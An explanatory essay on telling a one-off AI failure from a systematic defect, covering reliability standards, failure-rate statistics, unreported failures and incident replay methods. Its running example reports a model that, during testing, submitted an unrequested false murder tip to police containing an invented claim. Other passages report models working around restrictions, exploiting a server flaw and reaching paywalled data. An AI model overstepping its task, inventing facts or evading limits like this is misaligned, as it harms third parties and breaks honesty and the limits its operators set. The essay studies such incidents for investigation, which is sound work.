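# Telling a one-off AI failure from a systematic defect after a single incident

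## What makes a failure one-off or systematic

The first report of an AI failure usually concerns a single event, such as one collision or one wrong diagnosis. Somebody then has to judge whether the event was an accident that is unlikely to recur or the first visible result of a flaw that will cause more failures. A wrong judgment can leave a dangerous product in service or lead a team to retrain a model because of a coincidence. Engineers faced the same choice with machines long before AI, and safety standards define both cases. Those definitions are a poor fit for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.

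A 2026 incident can be read as either a one-off failure or a systematic defect. On July 18, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of those pages carried a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms. The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*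 (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

This may have been a fluke, in which a random page, an unlucky output and a gap in the instructions happened to coincide. Or the model may put invented facts into any form it fills in unless someone forbids it, and the murder page was just where people noticed. The investigator needs to find out which explanation is true, and whether and in what circumstances the failure is likely to happen again if the system keeps running unchanged.

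A one-off failure comes from a chance draw or a rare coincidence, and no lasting feature of the system makes it likely to recur. A systematic defect is a lasting feature of the system that makes a class of failures likely whenever certain conditions, called trigger conditions, occur. The defect is latent until a failure reveals it.

### The older engineering distinction

IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, separates random hardware failures from systematic failures by their cause. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses the standard's definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware, such as a part wearing out. Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014) defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain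 cause", which can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or similar factors.

Engineers give random failures a failure rate and include it in the safety calculation, but they leave systematic failures out. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committee left them out because its members reasoned that a change could fix such failures permanently. The boundary between the two kinds is not perfectly clear, even for hardware. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Morgan (2018) thought the definition of random failure was incomplete and raised the case of a few stray photons hitting a bit in memory.

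Software does not wear out, so by this standard all its failures are systematic. But programmers noticed that many of these failures do not recur when the operation is retried. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) called faults that fail every time Bohrbugs and those that go away when one looks at them Heisenbugs. (Later authors often call the second kind Mandelbugs.) Gray conjectured that testing removes most Bohrbugs before release, and that the remaining faults appear only with a rare hardware condition, a full disk or counter, or two processes running in an unlucky order. His one experiment used the error logs of print-queue software on several dozen systems. Whenever a process detected a fault, it stopped and a twin process retried the operation. Of 132 software faults, only one also made the twin fail.

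The other 131 were not one-off failures, because the faulty code was still there after the retry. The surrounding state had changed. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number*, found signs that hard-to-reproduce bugs need more factors to coincide before they cause a failure. This also helps to explain why ordinary testing works much less well against such bugs, as Grottke, Kim and colleagues (2016) observe in *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs*.

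On February 25, 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an incoming Scud, and 28 American reservists died. The battery's software counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision whenever it converted the count, so the longer it ran without a restart, the less accurately it predicted where a target would be. A restart set the clock back to zero, so an investigator who rebooted the battery and repeated the engagement would have found nothing wrong.

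### Four questions instead of two categories

Learned systems fit the old categories even less well. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model given the same input takes a harmful action in 3 runs out of 100. This is not a random hardware failure, because no hardware has degraded, but it is not deterministic either. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* reproduces a note from an ISO technical report that puts the probability of a systematic failure at 1 once its conditions are met. Here the conditions are met and the probability is 0.03. Yet, as with a systematic failure, only a change to the model or to what surrounds it will alter that probability.

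Systems that do not sample pose a different difficulty. A driving system may always compute the same output from the same input, but no two moments of traffic supply the same input, and there is no written rule from which an engineer could work out which inputs cause the failure. It might happen only with one rare arrangement of shadows or with every pedestrian at dusk, and a single incident is not enough to determine which.

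So it is better to drop the single choice between "random" and "systematic" and ask four things separately:

1. How often does the system fail in the incident's own conditions?
2. How wide is the set of conditions in which it fails like this?
3. How often do those conditions arise in use?
4. Does one mechanism link the failures?

The answers can conflict. For example, three customer-service agents might each handle a million requests a month, and each might have been caught once paying a refund to the wrong customer.

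| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the incident's conditions | every time | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Width of the conditions | orders paid with one discontinued gift card | any refund request | requests containing one particular sentence |
| How often they arise | 1 request in a million | half of all requests | 1 request in 50 |
| Failures per month | 1 | 500 | 2,000 |
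| Mechanism | one | unknown | one |

If an investigator reran each incident twenty times, A would fail every time and B most likely never would. That evidence alone would suggest that A is broken and B was just unlucky, although A harms one customer a month and B harms five hundred. Agent C shows why investigators need to ask about width and frequency separately. Its trigger is very narrow, a single sentence, but that sentence is in the company's own email template and so appears all day.

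The last row matters most for the repair. If B's five hundred failures all come from one misread field, one fix removes them. If they are hundreds of unrelated errors, the agent is mediocre and there is no particular defect to find.

Conventional software also has faults that rarely occur but reproduce reliably under the right conditions. These are called Bohrbugs, and Yi-Min Wang and colleagues, in a 1997 passage that Word Spy's *Bohrbug* entry quotes, blamed many large network outages on rarely triggered ones.

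### A random output can express a lasting defect

Of the four questions, people most often let the first stand in for the rest, because a failure that disappears on the second run feels like chance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error of language models has this character. They took a fixed model, put each question to it at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

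error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of the individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. At 0 the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. The models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) date from 2025 and have since been overtaken. In all of them, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained this, so the researchers also split the answers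 to each question at the median length. Variance still made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, at about the same accuracy. Model size had no such consistent effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent on the hardest.

This means that an investigator will often be unable to reproduce on demand a failure that came at the end of a long agent run. That alone does not show that the failure was one-off. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model picks the wrong one with probability *p* each time it is asked. Under the Brier score, one of the three error measures that the researchers used, the total error is 2*p*, the squared bias is 2*p*² and the variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the total error, is therefore 1 − *p*. A model that goes wrong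 3 times in 100 scores 0.97, or almost all variance, even if it makes the same mistake each time because of a single flaw from its training. Any rare error on such a question looks like noise by this measure, whatever its cause.

This is no objection to the study, since Hägele and colleagues say they measure what errors look like, not how often they occur. Their method also needs a known right answer for each task, which exam questions have and visits to random webpages mostly don't. But the 3 percent failure rate is a property of the model, set by its training, even though chance determines which of the hundred runs fail. A sampled failure should be called one-off only if another is unlikely within the system's expected use, given the failure's rate in those conditions and how often the conditions arise.

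### What counts as the same failure

Judging whether a failure could happen again depends on which events the investigator would count as the same failure. These events make up the failure class, and where the investigator draws its boundary can change whether the failure is judged one-off or systematic.

Whether the Philadelphia tip looks like a one-off depends on how broadly the class of failure is defined. If the class is "false murder tips sent to the police", there is one known case, and few of the pages in the test can have given the model a chance to send another, so it looks like a fluke. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) uses a broader category, sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic also disclosed a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government site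 instead of stopping before submission, which brings the count to at least two. A still broader class is "persistence", Anthropic's label for most of the behaviours in the report, in which a model that cannot complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. That class also includes models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw and models that reached data behind a fee, so the tip would not count as a one-off within it.

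The tip doesn't fit that last label well, though, because nothing had blocked the model and its instructions had left forms open. The tip may be more like cases where a model invents facts to finish a task, and an investigator who chose that class would search different logs and count different runs.

A class of failures is useless if it is defined so narrowly that every event is unique and no system ever has a defect, or so loosely ("the model did something it shouldn't have") that every event belongs to a pattern. The fourth question is the best guide to how wide a class should be, because a class is useful when one mechanism produces its members and one repair would prevent them. Anthropic made a claim of this kind in September 2026 about a different set of incidents, in which Claude reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found two recurring issues: a tendency to disregard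 evidence that the internet was real, and a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

The mechanism is usually unknown on the first day of an investigation, so it is sensible to write down one narrow class and one wide class before opening any logs, and to give the verdict under both. Someone who has already seen the counts can too easily define the class to get the answer they wanted.

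Four methods supply the evidence. Replay runs the system again from the recorded state of the incident, many times if its output is random, to measure how often it fails there. Perturbation search varies the details of the incident to find how far the trigger conditions extend. Looking inside the model can show whether several failures share a mechanism. Probes, for instance, read information from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Record search and monitoring count failures of the same class in past logs and in continued use, where the trigger conditions arise at their natural rate.

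## What a single failure shows by itself

On the first day of an investigation, there is often little evidence beyond a count of one failure in some number of exposures. An exposure is an occasion on which the failure could have occurred, such as a mile driven, a patient scanned or a request answered. Investigators can use this count alone to estimate a range for the failure rate and to compare how well a one-off and a systematic defect each explain what happened. Both calculations need the number of exposures, and both go wrong if earlier failures were missed.

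A systematic defect can be given a failure rate even though it will fail every time its trigger conditions are exactly repeated. Nobody knows beforehand which circumstances cause the failure or when they will arise, and a probability expresses that uncertainty. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) give this answer in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* to an objection software experts once made to such rates. If a driving system misses every pedestrian in one kind of shadow, its failure rate per mile depends on how often that shadow occurs.

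### The range of rates after one failure, and after none

If a system has failed once in *n* exposures, the obvious estimate of its failure rate is 1/*n*, with very large uncertainty. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists exact 95% limits of 0.0253 and 5.57 for the expected number of events when one is observed. Dividing by *n* gives a failure rate between about 0.025/*n* and 5.6/*n*.

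If the true failure rate were at the lower limit, a run of *n* exposures would contain any failures only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, the run would contain one failure or none only 2.5% of the time. For one failure in 1,000 requests, the limits are about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180. The upper limit is about 220 times the lower limit, however large *n* is.

If there are no failures in *n* exposures, the result gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, about 3/*n* (the rule of three). At that rate, *n* exposures would pass without a failure only 5% of the time. So 1,000 requests without a failure suggest a rate below about 1 in 330. Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives 3.7 in 1,000 for the same case because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at the top of the range instead of 5%. Bland also calculates that an observer needs 229 trials for a 90% chance of seeing an event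 that happens once in 100 trials.

These formulas assume that the exposures are independent, but prompts in language model test sets often aren't. As Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, developers build many prompts from a few templates, and a model tends to respond similarly to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, a set of 1,000 prompts provides about as much information as 290 independent ones.

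### Weighing a one-off against a defect

Suppose a system without a certain defect fails in a particular way once in a million exposures, and the defect would raise that rate to one in a thousand. Before the incident, the investigator thinks 1% of systems like this one have the defect. The system is then exposed 1,000 times and fails once.

Out of 10,000 such systems, 100 would have the defect, and about 37 of those would fail exactly once in 1,000 exposures. Of the 9,900 without it, about 10 would fail exactly once. So 37 of the 47 systems with a single failure would have the defect, which raises the investigator's estimate of the probability of a defect from 1% to about 79%.

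The same calculation can be done with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if there is a defect than if the failure was a one-off:

likelihood ratio = (0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹⁹) / (0.000001 × 0.999999⁹⁹⁹) ≈ 368

The investigator started with odds of 1 to 99 that there was a defect. Multiplying those odds by 368 gives about 3.7 to 1, which is again a 79% probability.

The defect rate in this example, 1 in 1,000, gives the highest possible ratio, 368, because one failure in 1,000 exposures is most probable at that rate. A defect that caused a failure once in 10,000 exposures would give a ratio of 91. One that caused a failure once in 100 would give 0.44, slightly in favour of the one-off, because such a defect should have produced about ten failures by then.

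Now suppose that the single failure came in a million exposures, all of them checked. The 1-in-1,000 defect should have caused about a thousand failures. The evidence favours the one-off by a factor of about 10⁴³¹, which no reasonable prior could overcome. One failure is evidence for this defect if there were fewer than about 6,900 exposures, and evidence against it if there were more. A report of one failure that omits the number of exposures therefore gives almost no guidance.

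Even the million-exposure result only rules out a defect with a rate near 1 in 1,000. A defect whose trigger conditions arise once in a million exposures will produce the same count as chance does, as with the refund agent that failed on every order paid with one discontinued gift card. Such defects are common in ordinary software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No count of failures in normal use will distinguish a fault like that from a one-off, so an investigator has to recreate the conditions that trigger it.

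### Failures that nobody reports

If one failure is reported in a million exposures, the case for a one-off depends on the absence of the thousand failures expected from a systematic defect. Often the investigator knows only that nobody reported other failures. If people report only a fraction *s* of failures, the likelihood ratio for a defect over a one-off, given that single report, is about 1,000 × e^(−999*s*).

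| Share of failures reported | Reports to expect from the defective system | What a single report favours |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1,000 | one-off, by 10⁴³¹ to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | one-off, by 10⁴⁰ to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | one-off, by 22 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | defect, by 368 to 1 |

The verdict holds even if most failures go unreported, but it reverses if fewer than about 7 in 1,000 reach the investigator. If only 1 in 1,000 does, a million exposures provide no more evidence than a thousand fully observed ones.

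Whether reporting is that poor depends on the failure. Deaths in car crashes rarely go unrecorded. But the Philadelphia police would have counted no failures if Anthropic had not told them about the false murder tip. For a wrong answer in a chat window, which the user may not even recognise as wrong, a reporting rate of 1 in 1,000 seems plausible.

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades, because regulators rely partly on voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, notes that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. A lack of reports has the same weakness. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary, which means much more if 99% of residents responded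 than if 10% did. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, for any trial that found no harm, how thorough the methods for detecting it were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. An investigator who hears that an AI system "has never done this before" should ask the same questions.

### Harm decides which failures people notice

People are more likely to find out about failures that hurt someone. A false tip about a murder makes the news, while invented details in a newsletter sign-up form probably don't. Suppose people notice only the harmful failures, and 1 failure in 200 does harm. Each known incident then represents about 200 failures on average. In the example above, a single known incident in a million exposures would favour the defect by about 7 to 1, even though a single failure in a complete record would have cleared the system.

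The severity of the harm is weak evidence of whether the failure will recur. Whether anyone gets hurt depends mostly on the surroundings, such as who was crossing the road or which webpage the test picked. If a harmful setting is equally likely whether the failure was a one-off or came from a systematic defect, severity does not change the likelihood ratio. It counts as evidence only if the investigator has reason to think that this defect's failures are typically worse, or milder, than chance ones.

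People also mistake systematic defects for one-off failures. A serious accident usually needs several things to go wrong together, which makes the whole event look like a fluke. At Dhahran, the deaths required a Scud to arrive during one of the Patriot battery's long runs, but the timing error recurred on every such run.

### Why a repeat outweighs a clean run

The system that failed once in 1,000 exposures now has a 79% chance of being defective. If it fails again in the next 1,000, that chance rises to 99.9%, but if it doesn't, the chance falls only to 58%. Lowering it to the original 1% would take about 5,900 exposures in a row without a failure.

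The difference arises because a sound system has only about 1 chance in 1,000 of failing during that second run, whereas a defective one has a 37% chance of completing it without a failure. A second failure is therefore strong evidence of a defect, but a clean run is only weak evidence against one. More clean runs will eventually rule out the 1-in-1,000 defect, but *n* clean trials still leave open any defect with a failure rate below 3/*n*, which never reaches zero.

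According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a program run for some period without failure can give it only a 50:50 chance of running for the same period again before it fails. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation to give the program even odds of running for another billion. Safety rules for civil aircraft use a figure of that order.

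A repeat is strong evidence only if it is a real failure of the same class. Kaur distinguishes how often a model produces a harmful output from whether it can produce one at all. For the second question, a reproduced output has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the test procedure's false-alarm rate. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 50, a flagged repeat has a ratio of 50 to 1, which is good evidence but not proof. Two failures on the same day from one corrupted map file also shouldn't count as independent events.

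The asymmetry also depends on failures being rare. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model tested on 520 prompts, one with twice the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a single failure favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1, and a test with no failures favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a test with no failures favours the lower rate by almost 14 to 1. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because at the higher rate the model should have failed about five times.

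It may be possible to learn more from clean runs than the rule of three allows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce an undesirable behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which let the researchers forecast behaviours at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. The method needs access to the model and a behaviour defined in advance, so someone with only an incident report cannot use it.

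### Where the prior comes from

The 79% depends on the 1% prior. An investigator who started at 0.1% would end at 27%, and one who started at 10% would end at 98%. Critics of Bayesian methods object that the prior decides the answer, which is largely true after a single failure.

Further evidence soon reduces the disagreement. If the system fails again in the next 1,000 exposures, all three investigators end above 99%. Even before then, they can agree on the likelihood ratio if they agree on the two rates it compares.

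Leaving out the prior doesn't solve the problem either, because investigations begin only after failures. Suppose a company has a thousand products, all of them sound, and each has a thousand exposures a month at a failure rate of one in a million. On average, one product fails each month. An investigator without a prior will estimate its failure rate at 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times too high, and the 95% interval will not contain the true rate. The investigator can avoid this error only by knowing that most such products are sound, which is itself a prior. The company's record of past incidents, including how many turned out to come from a defect, is a sensible source for one.

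*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear reactor shutdown system that had to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. A run of 4,603 demands without a failure would support, with 99% confidence, the claim that the system met this requirement. If it failed once during testing, the same confidence would require 6,636 demands in total.

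The usual proposal after a failure was to fix the fault and start the test again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed that this can be too lenient, because it discards the failure along with the earlier successes. A team that can restart the same test as often as it likes will eventually pass it with a bad system. Littlewood and Wright used a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and gave no credit for the fix. On those assumptions, a system that fails on its first demand needs 6,634 further demands without a failure, while one that fails on demand 4,602 needs only 2,033.

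A uniform prior puts 99.9% of its weight on failure rates worse than 1 in 1,000, so it is less neutral than it looks. Bishop and colleagues instead used a method now known as conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a single expert belief, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000". Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that makes the system look worst. Here, that prior puts 99% of the weight at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1%, almost all of it from the expert's remaining doubt. The expert can't ignore that doubt, but a long run without failures can reduce it.

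Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to self-driving cars that have already had an accident. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The car would have to drive 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human, compared with 275 million under the classical calculation. If the assessor starts at 10% confidence, the figure is 476 million.

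To claim fewer than about 4 deaths per billion miles, a car with one death on its record must drive 1.15 billion miles under a uniform prior and 3.88 billion under the conservative one. Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that blames the death on "bad luck" and asks to keep testing the same design. If the car already had a very long clean record, the extra miles needed to restore the earlier claim level off at about 9 billion.

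Conservative inference is still open to the objection about priors, as the gap between 69 and 476 million miles shows. But it reduces the prior to one or two statements that an assessor can defend with evidence and a critic can attack. The method has to be applied afresh to each claim, because the worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a prior produces optimistic errors.

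Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that after any failure, a conservative assessor must stop assuming that the software is free of faults. If the assessor's confidence rested mainly on that assumption, no amount of later failure-free operation can restore that confidence.

The kind of failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs, a monitor that meets its target fails only through false alarms, so a single missed danger proves that the monitor falls short, however many successes follow. Only evidence that a monitor can meet its target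 and still occasionally miss a danger would change that conclusion. If the log recorded just "one failure", without its type, the same calculation would give a finite number of runs without failure after which the monitor could pass, and that number would be too optimistic.

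## Replaying the incident

An investigator who replays an incident can restore only the conditions that somebody saved. Much of the evidence disappears within days, because companies update models, servers restart, logs expire and webpages change.

### What to save first

Before anyone tries to explain the failure, the team should save:

- the model version, and the version of the product built around it
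- the complete input, including hidden instructions, earlier conversation and images
- every tool response or sensor reading, with its time
- the files, database or webpage that the system was acting on
- the sampling settings, the random seed and the current position in the stream of random numbers
- the serving software, the type of hardware and the server that answered

Investigators often overlook the product version. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in products built around the model and says that the API, which gives programmers direct access to Claude, was not affected. An investigator who had saved only the prompt and the model version and replayed them through the API would not have reproduced the problem.

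The position in the random stream is even easier to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state several times with its original seed and continued with a fixed script of actions. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Restoring the seed had restarted the random numbers from the beginning, while the original run was already partway through them when each state was saved. Once they also restored the position, every copy matched the original. So a replay has to be checked against the original recording, since two replays can agree with each other and both be wrong.

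### Four ways to run it again

Four procedures are called replay, and each is used to answer a different question. The last column shows how each applies to the false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police.

| Procedure | What it restores | Question | For the false tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | everything, including the random numbers | Is the record complete? | The model should write the same tip, word for word |
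| Resampling | everything up to a chosen point, then new random numbers | How often does the failure follow from here? | Show the model the police page 100 times |
| Counterfactual replay | everything except one factor | Does the failure depend on that factor? | Add an instruction not to submit forms |
| Complete rerun | only the original task | How often does the task end this way? | Start the test again with a new random page |

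All four replays need a copy of the police page, because a replay on the real site could send more false tips. The complete rerun would almost never reach a police site, so a hundred clean reruns would show little about what the model does with a tip form.

A successful exact replay confirms that the investigator has the right starting point for the other procedures, but it doesn't prove a systematic defect. If a model fails in 3 runs out of 100, repeating one of those three with the same random numbers will produce the failure every time, because it repeats the same unlucky draw.

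### Why exact replay often fails

Language models can give different answers to the same input even when they make no random choices. At a setting called temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at this setting. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

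The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. One user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

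When Thinking Machines made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Few outside investigators can ask a provider to make this change, and they cannot know how busy the server was during the incident. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents software that reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones, so investigators don't have to assume that they do. Shah found that a model on a local machine replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

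Faults in the serving system can also make a systematic defect look like chance. Three of them overlapped at Anthropic in August and early September 2025. InfoQ (2025) gives the details:

- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31.
- A server misconfiguration corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on August 25–28, and from Sonnet 4 between August 25 and September 2.
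- A compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's account. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server at random, there is a 3% chance that 20 replays all miss it. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Twenty replays in one conversation could all have reached a healthy server, or all a faulty one, so they should count as little more than one replay. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that mitigations for all three faults were in place by September 12. After that date, a replay of an August failure would probably have succeeded and made the failure look like a one-off.

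### Resampling from a chosen point

In resampling, the investigator gives the system the recorded history up to some point, lets it continue from there many times, and counts the failures. The random numbers don't need to match those from the original run.

A small number of replays gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If none of 20 replays fails, the failure rate from that point could still be as high as 14%. If 5 of the 20 fail, the exact 95% limits are about 9% and 49%. A failure that occurs in 3% of replays has a 54% chance of not appearing in 20, and the investigator would need 99 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. The original failure shouldn't be added to the count, because the investigator chose this history for its bad outcome and including it would bias the rate upward.

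The result also depends heavily on where the replay starts. Suppose an agent adopts a bad plan in 2% of its runs, and 90% of those runs then fail. Resampling from just after the agent adopts the plan gives a failure rate of 90%, while resampling from the start gives about 2%. Both rates are correct, but the 90% measures how committed the agent was by then, and the 2% is much closer to what users will experience.

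Resampling from many points in a run shows how the chance of success changes along the way. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for 47 failed runs of an agent that repairs bugs in real software, using an average of 331 continuations per run. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started before its sixth step and in 0 of 32 started after it. That step was a harmless-looking search that led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The largest drop in the chance of success typically came about 28% of the way through a run, usually before the agent had changed any code.

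In 30 of the 47 runs, though, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and no single step caused the failure. The largest drop is hard to locate even with hundreds of continuations. When the researchers simulated their full procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step only 28% of the time. A sharp drop also doesn't mean that the failure was a one-off, because the agent may make the same mistake in most of its runs.

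Shah also points out that resampling an early step redraws every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter just because the agent gets another chance at the important one. Shah solves this by looking for the last step at which resampling still significantly changes the outcome.

Researchers also resample the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. An investigator may suspect that one sentence led to the failure, but if they remove it, the model can write the same thought again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this by resampling repeatedly and measuring how resilient the sentence is, an approach that Senthooran Rajamanoharan proposed.

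### Changing one factor

A counterfactual replay needs a control. If an investigator edits one instruction and the agent then succeeds, the edit may have helped, or the agent might have succeeded on a second try without it.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often the second explanation applies. Their agents worked in a simulated back office for an online shop, issuing refunds, handling recalls and correcting stock records. For each of 62 failures, the researchers restored the state before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with one that another AI model proposed, and let the agent continue five times. As a control, they did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted that success rate. When they replayed from a random step without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, so without the control a useless fix would have seemed to work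 about that often.

In one of these failures, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven models proposed a better email at that step, and with it the agent succeeded in 5 of 5 continuations, against 1 of 5 with the original. Another model changed the refund issued one step earlier, and the agent succeeded in 0 of 5 continuations, against 3 of 5 without the change. The refund change looks harmful, but with so few runs, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in six even if the change had no effect.

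When replaying an agent's run, an important factor to change is the record of the agent's own mistakes. Each action stays in the context, the text that the model reads before its next action, so one early error can influence everything that follows. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, Chen and colleagues took a wrong claim from a model's reasoning and presented the identical words as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. If an agent fails in almost every continuation from step 50, it may be following its own error from step 10. Replaying step 50 with that error removed from the history would test this.

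The error may also have changed the agent's environment, such as the files it was working on. In ChainSWE, a test of coding agents, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code from their own earlier repairs. Removing a mistake from the history while leaving the damaged files in place creates a situation that could never have occurred. To measure the error's full effect, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting from before it happened or repairing both the history and the files.

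### Would this particular run have failed?

Most counterfactual replays draw new random numbers after the change, so they measure how often the system would fail with the change in place. Statisticians call this the effect of an intervention. A counterfactual in the strict sense describes how the original run would have ended with the change but the same random numbers.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives this idea a precise form for language models. The method treats each token as the one with the highest value of

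log *pᵢ* + *gᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the model's probability for token *i* and *gᵢ* is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. This picks every token with exactly the right probability, and it separates the model's part of the choice from chance. An algorithm then infers noise values that could have produced the recorded text, and applies the same noise after the change.

The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose a model had a 3% chance of paying a wrong refund, and paid it. An extra instruction would have cut that chance to 1%, so new runs with the instruction will fail 1% of the time. But the noise in the original run was already unusually favourable to the refund, and with that same noise the instruction would have prevented the payment only two times in three.

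The 1% is the relevant figure for recurrence, though a court deciding whether the missing instruction caused the loss might consider the two-thirds. That two-thirds depends on the assumption about noise, because other ways of modelling chance fit the same 3% and 1% but would put it anywhere from 67% to 100%. In agent runs, as Shah notes, it is also hard to keep the noise matched once the texts diverge. Ordinary replays with new random numbers are usually enough to judge whether a failure was one-off.

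### When the replay leaves the recording

A recording contains only what happened, so it stops being reliable once the system does something different in the replay. This is a familiar problem with self-driving cars.

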